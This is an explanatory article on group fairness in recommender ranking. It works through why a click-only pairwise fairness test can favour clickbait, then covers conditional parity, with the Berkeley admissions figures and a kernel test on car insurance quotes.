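# Group fairness in ranking, conditioned on engagement after the click

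## How recommenders rank items, and what group fairness asks of them

A recommender system selects items for a user from a collection too large to look through, as YouTube does with videos and Spotify does with songs. The user normally sees a ranked list, and items near the top get more clicks, partly because of their position. A high position therefore benefits whoever made the item. Group fairness in ranking is the study of how positions are distributed among groups of items, such as videos by creators of different ethnic groups, and of what would count as an equal chance for each group.

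Researchers have defined an equal chance in many ways. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (Verma, Gao and Shah, 2020) collected twenty-five definitions from six years of conference papers. One of them comes from *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019), in which a team at Google proposed comparing groups only among clicked items that drew the same amount of engagement afterwards, such as time spent or a purchase. The team added this restriction because of clickbait, which users click on but do not value once they have opened it. The proposal is a case of conditional parity, the requirement that groups fare equally when some chosen variable is held fixed. It builds on how large recommenders rank items and on older fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals.

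### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Running an elaborate model over millions of items at every visit would take too much computation, so large services split the work into stages. A retrieval stage uses fast, coarse methods to pick candidates that might suit the user. A slower, more precise model, called the ranker, then scores the candidates and sorts them by score. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes retrieval as cutting millions of items down to hundreds or thousands. At the video service Facebook Watch, a few hundred candidates reached the ranker, according to *CAM2* (2023).

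*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by YouTube engineers, outlines how a large video recommender works. The system first generates a short list of candidate videos. A model then predicts several things the user might do with each one, including whether the user will click and how long they will watch after clicking. A formula combines these predictions into a single ranking score. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the order for other aims, such as diversity.

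Beutel and colleagues describe the same arrangement in symbols. A query is one request for recommendations, meaning a user together with the context, such as the time or the device. For each item that the user sees, the system later records two facts:

- y, the click: 1 if the user clicked the item and 0 if not.
- z, the post-click engagement: what the user did after clicking, such as watching for eleven minutes, leaving a rating or buying something. Without a click, z is 0.

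The ranker has to order the candidates before the user clicks or engages with any of them, so it uses the predicted probability of a click, ŷ, and the predicted engagement, ẑ. A scoring function g(ŷ, ẑ) combines the two predictions into one number, and the user sees the items with the highest scores. Beutel and colleagues require only that g be monotonic, so that a higher prediction never lowers an item's score.

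The commonest choice for g is a weighted sum:

g = w₁ŷ + w₂ẑ

Suppose the ranker predicts a 30% chance of a click and one minute of watching for one video, and a 10% chance and twelve minutes for a second. With a weight of 1 on the click and 0.01 on each minute, the scores are 0.31 and 0.22, so the first video ranks higher. Raising the weight on each minute to 0.05 changes the scores to 0.35 and 0.70, which reverses the order even though the predictions are the same. The weights depend on what the company wants from its users, and engineers usually settle them by experiment on live traffic. Hsu and colleagues name Meta, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Spotify among the platforms that report or hint at some variant of this formula.

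YouTube has since replaced hand-tuned weights with a learned function. In its simplest form, with a single objective, the function Wu and colleagues derive sorts videos by a product:

p_click / (p_click + p_leave) × lift

Here p_click is the chance that a user who looks at the video clicks it, and p_leave is the chance that the user abandons the list at that point. The lift is how much more long-term reward the service expects if the user clicks this video than if the user leaves. When the lift is positive, the score still rises with the chance of a click and with the value of what follows the click.

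Recommenders are still divided into stages, even though language-model methods can now generate items directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that such generative models most often serve as one retrieval channel, which passes between a hundred and more than a thousand candidates to a ranker. The best-known attempt to do without a ranker is OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Showing users the model's own top results increased time spent in the app by only 0.01%, compared with 0.54% when a second model chose among its 512 candidates. Yandex has gone further toward a single system. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two ranking stages at Yandex Music with one model, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. Within that model, though, one part still proposes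 candidates and another orders them by a weighted sum of predictions.

A fairness test of the ranker covers only the items that retrieval passes to it. If retrieval drops most videos by one group of creators, even a flawless ranker cannot bring them back. Hsu and colleagues, who study fairness to users, show that retrieval can be the bottleneck even when every later stage is fair. Beutel and colleagues assume that the candidate set is in some sense fair and leave defining that fairness to later research.

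### Fairness to items and fairness to users

Most items come from a person or a business. If a social network ranks the posts of one demographic group too low, fewer people see them. Beutel and colleagues also give the example of a website that personalises its comment section. If it ranks one group's comments low, that group has less of a voice there, even if no comments are deleted. On a marketplace, the group would lose sales. In all these cases the harm falls on whoever made the items. To look for it, one attaches a sensitive attribute s to every item (s = 0 or s = 1 for two groups) and compares how the ranker treats each group of items.

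Rankings can also be unfair to users. Hsu and colleagues consider a job site where one demographic group mostly wants postings that look attractive, while another wants postings that fit their background. The site uses a single set of weights on predicted clicks and predicted applications for both groups, and ordinary tuning tends to suit the majority. Members of the minority then get worse recommendations, even if the site treats employers fairly. Conversely, a music service might please all its listeners with songs by a few famous artists while other artists go unheard.

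Beutel and colleagues focus on items. But harm to a group of items can coincide with harm to a group of users, since those users may be the items' main audience. One can look for this by computing any item-side measure separately for each user group. For example, a social network might rank posts on some topic too low for only one demographic group of readers.

### Criteria for yes-or-no decisions

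Most group fairness terms come from work on classifiers, models that sort cases into "yes" and "no". The standard example is a bank's decision on a loan. Here d = 1 if the bank approves an applicant, y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and s is the applicant's group.

**Demographic parity** requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group:

P(d = 1 | s = 0) = P(d = 1 | s = 1)

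Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A bank could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. The requirement can also rule out perfectly accurate decisions. If 60 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 30 of 100 in group 1 would repay, a bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and fail to meet it. The bank could meet it by approving 45 from each group, but would then have to refuse 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would default.

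Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed to compare people with the same outcome. **Equality of opportunity** requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(d = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) = P(d = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)

The bank with perfect foresight passes because it approves everyone who would repay. A bank that approved 48 of the 60 good applicants in group 0 (80%) but only 15 of the 30 in group 1 (50%) would fail.

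**Equalized odds** adds the same requirement for applicants who would default, so that both kinds of error are equally common in each group:

P(d = 1 | y = c, s = 0) = P(d = 1 | y = c, s = 1), for c = 0 and c = 1

**Calibration** concerns the predicted probability ŷ behind the decision, and requires that among people in a group who receive the prediction p, a share p turn out positive:

P(y = 1 | ŷ = p, s = a) = p, for every p and each group a

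If a hundred applicants from one group each get a repayment probability of 0.7, about seventy should repay, and the same should hold in the other group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification* that ordinary training tends to produce this property, as long as the model can detect group membership from its data. Equal error rates are harder to achieve, because even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates when the groups differ in how often the outcome y is positive. Critics object that forcing the rates to be equal makes decisions worse for some group than they need to be. *Classification* responds that unequal error rates show who bears the burden of mistakes. It concedes, however, that equality of opportunity treats y as a measure of merit, so equal rates achieve little if y is a poor measure.

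### Why rankings call for pairs

Equality of opportunity does not transfer directly to a recommender, because a ranker orders items instead of accepting or rejecting them. A click can take the place of repayment, so that y = 1 marks an item the user wanted, but there is no acceptance rate for such items to compare between groups. Suppose, as Beutel and colleagues do, that a user clicked an item whose predicted click probability was 0.6. The prediction was 0.4 too low, but if every other candidate had a prediction below 0.6, the item still ranked first. If forty other candidates had predictions of 0.7, the same item would have ranked below all of them.

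A position cut-off could count the top ten items as a "yes". This gives a usable number, but an item can then change from "yes" to "no" only because the query has stronger candidates, and the cut-off treats eleventh place the same as two-hundredth. Since an item's position depends on the other items in the ranking, a sensible definition of error has to take them into account.

The remedy is to take two candidates for the same query, one that the user clicked and one that the user did not, and check which of them the ranker placed higher. This question has a right answer. Ranking thus turns into a long series of yes-or-no decisions about pairs, and error rates are available again. Writing g(j) for the score of item j, Beutel and colleagues define

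pairwise accuracy = P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0 ), where j and k are candidates for the same query

Pairwise accuracy is the probability that a clicked item ranks above an unclicked candidate for the same query. If a query has five candidates and the user clicks the one in second place, that item ranks above three of the other four, so its pairwise accuracy is 3/4. If the clicked item were in fourth place, its accuracy would be 1/4. Ranking the candidates at random would give an average of 1/2. In classification, this quantity is called the AUC, the area under the curve that plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. The comparison stays within one query because clicks from different queries are not comparable. One user's click on a cooking video is no evidence that the video should rank above a football match for another user.

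The older fairness criteria can be restated once errors are defined over pairs of items. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ranking restaurants for students who prefer cheap places, while being fair to French and Mexican restaurants. Demographic parity requires that a French restaurant rank above a Mexican one as often as the reverse, whatever the prices. Equality of opportunity requires that a cheap French restaurant be as likely to rank above an expensive Mexican one as a cheap Mexican restaurant is to rank above an expensive French one. Equalized odds adds no further requirement here, because each misordered pair is already two errors, with one item too low and the other too high.

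Comparing pairs across groups can also reveal a disparity that checking each group separately would miss. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) trained a model on records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They compared defendants who did not reoffend with defendants who went on to commit violent offences. The model rated the non-reoffender as safer in 74% of pairs where both defendants were Black and 70% of pairs where both were white, so within groups it was slightly more accurate for Black defendants. In mixed pairs, it favoured white defendants, rating a white non-reoffender as safer than a Black reoffender 81% of the time, but a Black non-reoffender as safer than a white reoffender only 60% of the time.

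For a recommender, the simplest fairness test of this kind compares pairwise accuracy for clicked items across item groups. If the accuracies are equal, the ranker satisfies click-only pairwise fairness. Like equality of opportunity for loans, this does not guarantee the groups equal shares of the high positions. If users seldom click a group's items, those items may rank low in most lists, and the ranker still passes as long as it ranks the group's clicked items as accurately as the other group's.

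## Why a fairness test that counts only clicks can favour clickbait

With s(j) for the group of item j, click-only pairwise fairness is the condition

P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0, s(j) = 0 ) = P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0, s(j) = 1 )

where j and k are again candidates for the same query. The condition refers only to the clicked item's group, so the unclicked item k may come from either one. Post-click engagement, z, does not appear at all. A click on a video that the user closes after four seconds counts as much as a click on one that the user watches to the end.

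Beutel and colleagues find this metric intuitive but object that it "possibly runs the risk of promoting clickbait that users don't ultimately value". They state the risk in that one sentence and do not test it, for example by training a ranker to meet the click-only condition and checking whether clickbait rose in its lists. The objection therefore depends on an argument and on what other researchers and companies have found about its premises.

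### The argument and a worked example

The argument runs as follows:

1. Users click on some items that they do not value once they have opened them.
2. Clickbait makes up a larger share of clicked items in some groups than in others.
3. A good ranker places clickbait lower than valued items, because it predicts engagement as well as clicks.
4. The group with more clickbait therefore has lower pairwise accuracy, and the click-only test reports a gap even if the ranker treats similar items from both groups alike.
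5. Engineers who set out to close the gap may end up ranking that group's clickbait higher.

A click-only test can favour clickbait because it counts an error whenever a clicked item ranks below an unclicked one. Suppose a user clicks a video with a misleading thumbnail and leaves at once. The ranker had placed an unclicked documentary above that video because it predicted that the user would watch the documentary for twelve minutes. That order was probably good for the user, but the test counts it as an error.

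Now take two groups of items, A and B. Users value 80% of the items they click from group A, and the other 20% are clickbait. For group B the split is 50/50. In both groups, a clicked item that the user values ranks above an unclicked candidate 90% of the time, and clicked clickbait does so 50% of the time. If every clicked item enters the same number of pairs, the pairwise accuracies are

A: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

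B: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

The ranker fails the test by 12 percentage points, although it places valued items equally well in both groups and does the same with clickbait. The gap comes entirely from the mix of items. If a and b are the shares of valued items among the two groups' clicks, and the ranker's accuracy is v for valued items and c for clickbait, then

gap = (a − b) × (v − c)

which here is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The factor v − c measures how far the ranker separates valued items from clickbait, so a ranker that does this better gets a worse fairness score. If clickbait ranked above unclicked candidates only 30% of the time, the gap would grow to 0.18. A ranker with an accuracy of 80% for both kinds of item would pass with no gap at all.

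Ranking B's valued items higher cannot close the gap by itself. Even if they beat every unclicked candidate, B would reach only 0.75. Ranking B's clickbait higher can do it, if its accuracy rises from 50% to 74%:

B: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.82

Engineers could close the gap in other ways. They could rank A's valued items lower, at 75% instead of 90%, which would bring A down to 0.70 and help nobody. They could also push A's clickbait to the bottom of every list and raise B's valued items to 94%, so that both groups scored 0.72. Closing the gap can therefore involve ranking clickbait higher, but it doesn't have to. However, a measure built only from clicks gives engineers no reason to prefer the harmless solution.

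### How a ranker can pass while placing good items too low

The same averaging can also hide real unfairness. Suppose a different ranker treats group A as before, but places B's valued items correctly only 74% of the time and B's clickbait 90% of the time. Group B's accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.82, equal to A's. The ranker passes the test, although people in group B who make valued items get lower positions than those in group A.

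| Ranker | A: valued / clickbait | B: valued / clickbait | A overall | B overall | Click-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats similar items alike | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.70 | Fails |
| Lifts B's clickbait | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Passes |
| Places B's good items too low | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Passes |

If low engagement reliably marked clickbait, comparing the groups at each engagement level, as Beutel and colleagues propose, would reverse all three verdicts.

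Other fairness criteria share this weakness if they treat a click as proof that an item deserved its place. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, define one kind of creator fairness by how often the system recommends a group's relevant items. An item might count as relevant, for example, if the user would click it when shown it. Their example has 210 users and three creators, the third of whom makes low-quality content that almost nobody wants. Guaranteeing every creator the same minimum exposure forces the system to recommend this third creator. The problem is avoided if the minimum is scaled to each creator's total relevance, which is 1 for the third creator and 59 for the second, who makes good niche content.

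The protection disappears if relevance is measured by clicks and the third creator turns to clickbait. If half of all users would click the third creator's thumbnails, that creator's total would rise to 105. The scaled rule would then guarantee the third creator nearly twice as many recommendations as the second creator.

### Evidence that clicks and value come apart

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that were likely to get views. YouTube changed its whole ranking system because, as *Why We Focus on Watch Time* told creators that year, this had rewarded attracting clicks more than keeping viewers engaged. The post mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. A later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, describes a user looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The user clicks a video whose thumbnail suggests it contains footage, but finds a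 person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video is the same. A click-only test would count each click in favour of the video.

YouTube began to rank by watch time in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%, but total watch time rose. Three YouTube engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, later explained in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) that ranking by click-through rate often promotes deceptive videos that users do not finish. A YouTube spokeswoman also told Fortune (2019) that the change was meant to reduce deceptive clickbait. The fall in views suggests that many earlier clicks had led to little watching, but the rise in watch time does not prove that users were more satisfied, since watch time is also a flawed measure.

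The change also moved income from some creators to others. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer who later co-wrote the fairness paper with Beutel, recalls phone calls from people whose views and advertising revenue had dropped sharply. One had quit a job to make videos Goodrow considered misleading, and now feared being unable to pay the mortgage. If most such creators had belonged to one demographic group, a click-only test could have made the change look unfair to that group.

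Facebook had the same trouble with its News Feed. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that posts with clickbait headlines got many clicks, so the feed showed them to more people and placed them higher. When Facebook surveyed its users, however, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. The company added two signals to its ranking: whether people spent time away from Facebook after following a link or came straight back, and how many people liked, discussed or shared a story compared with how many clicked on it. The survey asked about kinds of headline, not articles that people had just opened, so it supports the point only indirectly.

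The decline of Upworthy, a site famous for clickbait headlines, fits this account. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) reports that the site's business collapsed after Facebook began to measure reading time, and that it had only 20 million unique visitors in November 2014. The paper dates Facebook's change to November 2013, nine months before the announcement by El-Arini and Tang, which makes it hard to attribute the collapse to a single update.

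Clickbait continued despite these measures. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook was making another change to combat it, very similar to its 2014 change. In February 2026, Google updated Discover, its feed of recommended articles, partly to reduce "sensational content and clickbait" (Google, 2026).

Misleading videos still reach very large audiences on YouTube too. Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Clicks from Baits*, collected videos from eight countries and had two trained annotators compare each thumbnail with its video. The 1,359 videos that both annotators judged misleading had a total of more than 7.6 billion views, or about 5.6 million each. The researchers deliberately searched for such videos, so these figures don't show how common misleading videos are.

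A rise in clicks can also come from better recommendations. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an experiment in which a news site's click-through rate rose after it personalised its recommendations. Because clickbait headlines often have the same effect, the researchers also checked what readers did after clicking. The share of cancelled clicks stayed constant, readers still read about half of each article, and the time they spent after a click rose by 1.67%. These results suggest better recommendations rather than clickbait, which the click-through rate alone could not have shown.

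*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that "like" feedback reflects satisfaction more closely than clicks do.

### Whether groups differ in their share of clickbait

There is much less evidence that some groups have more clickbait among their clicked items. Naveed and colleagues gathered equal numbers of misleading and honest videos from each country, so their data cannot show whether the share of misleading videos differs between countries. An earlier version of the study, *ThumbnailTruth* (2025), found that misleading thumbnails from developing countries tended towards absurd scenes and fake hacks, while those from developed countries more often exaggerated celebrity news or personal drama. If users abandon one style sooner than the other, groups of creators from different countries would get different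 engagement from the same number of clicks. Neither version measured this, and neither divided creators by ethnicity, gender or any other demographic attribute.

The premise is still plausible, because the argument needs only some difference between the groups, however small. But with shares of 80% and 75% in the worked example, the gap would be 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which an engineer could reasonably ignore. The objection is therefore strongest for groups whose items differ a lot in topic or format, and weak for groups that make similar items.

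Beutel and colleagues report that the direction of unfairness can depend on how much users engage after the click, which a single figure for all clicks would have hidden. Google's ranker placed the studied group's items too low when users engaged little, and slightly too high when they engaged a lot.

### How rewards for engagement change what creators make

The share of clickbait in a group also depends on what the ranker rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game between creators who compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality and how many "gaming tricks" to use, such as a sensational title. Both quality and tricks raise engagement, which may mean clicks, watch time or shares. Tricks raise it with less effort, but users dislike them. The platform excludes any item that would leave the user worse off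 than seeing nothing, then recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement score.

In the simplest version, which Immorlica and colleagues apply to sensational posts on Twitter, the formulas are

user's benefit = quality − tricks / t + α

engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the user's benefit from an item with neither quality nor tricks, and γ, which is below 1, is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. Let t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0, so that tricks take no effort. An honest post with a quality of 0.5 gives the user a benefit of 1.5 and scores 0.5 for engagement. A rival adds tricks of 1.5 to a post of the same quality. The user's benefit falls to 0, the lowest the user will accept, but the engagement score rises to 2.0 and the platform recommends the rival's post. Every creator has the same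 incentive to add tricks, and competition drives the user's benefit down to zero.

If the platform instead picked at random among tolerable items, creators would have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and the user would get a benefit of 1. Engagement-based ranking can thus be worse for users than random recommendations. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance and a positive α. When tolerance varies, either method can be better for users. If it varies enough, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, though platforms can seldom observe quality directly.

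Tricks and quality also tend to rise together in the model, because a creator who adds tricks must also add quality to keep the user from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They used the anger that readers saw in a tweet as a measure of tricks and its number of favourites as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the feeds that Twitter ranked by engagement. Favourites are a form of engagement, so the survey provides limited support for a claim about quality.

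The worked example treats every clicked item as either valued or clickbait, but in practice a good video may have a misleading title. The objection to the click-only test still holds, because it requires only that some clicks lead to more value than others.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses a different model, which suggests that platforms can change what creators make by changing what they reward. In this model, quality collapses under a rule that gives viewers relevant content but creators no incentive to make an effort. A minimum quality standard restores part of the incentive. Able creators do just enough to meet the standard, and less able ones drop out.

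Neither model includes demographic groups, but incentives of this kind would matter for a fairness test that engineers apply repeatedly. Suppose they close the gap in the worked example by raising B's accuracy on clickbait to 74%. Creators in group B now gain more from clickbait, so they make more of it, and the share of valued items among B's clicks falls from 50% to 40%. B's overall accuracy drops to 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.80, and the gap reopens. To close it again, the engineers would have to raise B's accuracy on clickbait to about 77%.

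## Conditional parity: comparing groups with a chosen variable held fixed

The click-only test misleads in the worked example because it averages over different mixes of clicked items. Comparing groups on similar items removes the problem. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, defined this kind of comparison in general terms. Their examples come from employment, policing, university admissions and car insurance. They do not discuss ranking or clickbait, so the team at Google had to extend the idea to recommenders.

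### The definition

A woman who accuses a consulting firm of gender discrimination normally compares herself with men in the same position. In doing so, she accepts that the firm may treat different positions differently, for example by paying senior staff more. Ritov and colleagues conclude that anyone claiming discrimination must name both the sensitive attribute, here gender, and the variable on which different treatment is acceptable, here position. They call the second the discriminatory attribute, but "conditioning variable" is a clearer name because the comparison holds it fixed.

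Let x be the outcome, s the sensitive attribute and h the conditioning variable. The outcome satisfies conditional parity at h = c if

distribution of x given s = a and h = c = distribution of x given s = b and h = c, for all groups a and b

If this is true at every value c, then x satisfies conditional parity given h. Statistically, x is independent of s given h, so once you know an employee's position, learning their gender gives you no more information about their salary.

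Conditional parity requires the whole distribution to match across groups, not only the average. Suppose every senior woman earns $80,000, while half of the senior men earn $60,000 and the other half $100,000. The averages are equal, but conditional parity fails. For a yes-or-no outcome, matching averages is enough, because the share of "yes" determines the whole distribution.

Real data almost never show exact equality, so Ritov and colleagues also define an approximate version. It needs a measure d of the distance between two distributions. The outcome satisfies ε-conditional parity at h = c if the largest distance between any two groups is at most ε:

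max over a, b of d( x given s = a, h = c ; x given s = b, h = c ) ≤ ε

For promotions, d could be the difference between two promotion rates. A firm that promotes 12% of its junior women and 15% of its junior men then meets the condition for ε = 0.03 but not for ε = 0.02. The definition leaves both d and ε open, so whoever applies it has to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

Whether a practice counts as discrimination can depend on which variable is held fixed. In *Hively v. Ivy Tech* (2017), the majority of a US appeals court wrote that nobody can discriminate by sexual orientation without also discriminating by sex. Ritov and colleagues disagree. They hold fixed the gender a person is attracted to, so equal treatment of the sexes means treating a lesbian like a straight man and a gay man like a straight woman. An employer could do both and still treat lesbians differently from straight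 women.

Such an employer would be unusual, though. An employer who refuses to hire gay men and lesbians treats a lesbian worse than a straight man, and so fails the comparison that Ritov and colleagues propose, as the court's majority would expect. But on the same facts, the employer passes if sexual orientation is the variable held fixed, because lesbians then fare no worse than gay men.

### Older criteria as special cases

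Several standard criteria turn out to be conditional parity with different choices of x and h:

| Criterion | Outcome compared | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decision | Nothing |
| Equalized odds | Decision | True outcome, at each of its values |
| Equality of opportunity | Decision | True outcome, at the favourable value only |
| Calibration, in the sense of equal meaning across groups | True outcome | Predicted score |

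Ritov and colleagues derive the first three. To show how much the choice of variable matters, they cite an American Civil Liberties Union figure that an African American adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. This comparison holds nothing fixed, so it tests demographic parity. If cannabis use differed between the groups, police who charged every user and nobody else would fail this test, like the bank with perfect foresight, but would pass equalized odds. Ritov and colleagues give no figures on cannabis use, so the example shows which comparison to make but not whether the charges were fair.

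Demographic parity still suits cases where no difference between people should count, such as a public secondary school allocating its places by lottery.

Causal criteria also fit the definition. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group, given what is known about that person. Ritov and colleagues add a causal version of equalized odds, and motivate it with a model that predicts a driver's accident risk from past driving. Poor drivers have worse records and are more likely to be disabled in an accident. Predictions therefore differ between disabled and other drivers even among those with the same outcome, so the model fails equalized odds. It satisfies the causal version because disability has no effect on the prediction.

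Other researchers had already compared groups in this way. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed dividing cases by legitimate factors and changing decisions within each division until the groups had equal rates. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, call the resulting condition conditional statistical parity. In their example, courts should detain equal shares of Black and white defendants among those with the same number of prior convictions. They present it as easing two weaknesses of "fairness through blindness", which only forbids an algorithm to use race. Under that rule, the remaining factors usually correlate with race to some degree, and racial disparities do not necessarily shrink. Ritov and colleagues' definition is broader because it allows any kind of outcome and compares whole distributions.

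### The Berkeley admissions

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley's graduate division admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. As Ritov and colleagues recount, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared men and women within each department and found a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women". Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

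The figures for the six largest departments, which *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* reproduces, show how this happened:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
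| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but overall the six departments admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants.

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Statistics*, removed the effect of department choice by giving both sexes the same mix of departments. They averaged each sex's admission rates across departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, and got 39% for men and 43% for women.

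At Berkeley neither kind of parity held exactly. Ritov and colleagues use the case to make the point that conditional parity and demographic parity do not imply each other. Suppose one department admits 60% of both sexes and another admits 20% of both. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 80 of 100 women to the second, the university admits 52% of the men and 28% of the women, so parity holds within each department but not across the university.

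The totals can also match while the departments discriminate. If 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two departments, and one admits 60% of the men and 40% of the women while the other does the reverse, the university admits half of each sex. Similarly, the ranker that placed group B's valued items too low passed the click-only test because its errors on clickbait offset those low placements. Ritov and colleagues consider such cancellation rare in practice. It may be more common once engineers adjust a system until its totals match, because they can reach that target without correcting the underlying errors.

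Causal definitions of parity compare people's outcomes with those they would have had in another social group. Under these definitions, parity within every stratum does guarantee overall parity, according to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Both sides of the comparison involve the same people, so a difference of zero in every department averages to zero overall. But admission records alone cannot establish what would have happened to someone in another group, so the comparison also requires assumptions.

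The Berkeley comparison also takes applicants' choice of department as given. If a department had discouraged women from applying, comparing admission rates within that department would not reveal it. Ritov and colleagues warn more generally that conditioning on a proxy for the sensitive attribute can make conditional parity an empty requirement.

### What happens when a fair score is processed further

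Conditional parity is invariant under post-processing, meaning that if x satisfies it, so does any function f(x). If two groups have the same distribution of x, they also have the same distribution of f(x). A bank whose credit scores satisfy conditional parity can therefore set any cut-off, or sort the scores into grades, without creating a gap between groups. Ritov and colleagues suggest using this property to build fair systems by training models only on features that satisfy conditional parity.

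Equal approval rates at one cut-off don't guarantee equal score distributions, so moving the cut-off can make the rates unequal.

The function must also depend only on x, which limits how useful the property is for a recommender. Suppose a ranker predicts clicks (ŷ) and engagement (ẑ), and each prediction, taken separately, has the same distribution in two item groups. In group A, items with a high ŷ also have a high ẑ, while in group B they have a low ẑ. A weighted sum of the two then gives group A more of the highest scores. Parity would carry over to the score only if it held for the two predictions jointly. Even then, an item's position would also depend on the scores of competing items, so it would not be a function of the item's own score alone.

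If a score does not satisfy the condition, engineers can sometimes restore parity by adding randomness. Ritov and colleagues tried this for equalized odds in a simulation with two groups of different average ability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The best available prediction scored 0.1898 in one group and 0.1820 in the other. Reducing the output to two categories raised these scores to 0.2064 and 0.1990, and the randomised, non-discriminatory version scored 0.2092 and 0.2001. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the coarser output, although a single simulation is weak evidence about the loss in other settings.

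### A test on car insurance quotes

When the conditioning variable is a category such as a university department, one can compare the groups category by category. This is difficult when the variable is continuous, because few cases share exactly the same value. Ritov and colleagues use a test from Zhang and colleagues (2012) that handles continuous variables without dividing them into bands.

The kernel test measures any association that remains between the outcome and the sensitive attribute after accounting for the conditioning variable. An ordinary partial correlation detects only straight-line relationships, while the kernel test also covers a very large family of curved ones. Kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are, make the calculation manageable. The test combines all the remaining associations into one number, which would be zero if conditional parity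 held exactly and the data were unlimited. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least as large as the observed one if conditional parity were true.

Ritov and colleagues applied the test to 98,441 car insurance quotes that ProPublica journalists had obtained. Consumer advocates suspected insurers of overcharging drivers in minority neighbourhoods, and insurers answered that accident risk was higher there. Only the zip code varied between quotes, which were all for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. The conditioning variable was the risk in each zip code, measured as the amount insurers paid out in liability claims per insured car.

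For California, the researchers tested two hypotheses about each insurer. The first was that quotes did not depend on the zip code's percentage of minority residents once risk was held fixed. The second replaced this percentage with whether the state classed the zip code as "underserved", meaning that it had many uninsured drivers, low incomes and a population at least two-thirds minority. The state classed 145 of the 1,648 zip codes as underserved.

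| Insurers | p-value, minority percentage | p-value, underserved or not |
|---|---|---|
| Allstate, Farmers, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide, State Farm and USAA | below 0.001 for each | below 0.001 for each |
| Progressive | below 0.001 | 0.365 |
| Mercury | 0.925 | 0.648 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 0.488 | 0.456 |

Seven of the nine insurers failed the first test, and six failed the second. In Illinois (excluding Chicago, which has its own pricing law) and Texas, every insurer tested failed the first test, with p-values below 0.001.

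Progressive failed the test only when the researchers entered minority share as a percentage. To find out why, they split the zip codes into two groups at nine cutoffs, from 10% to 90% minority, and repeated the test for each split. Four of the nine splits gave a p-value below 0.05. Turning a continuous sensitive attribute into two groups can therefore hide a disparity, because the test no longer detects differences within each group.

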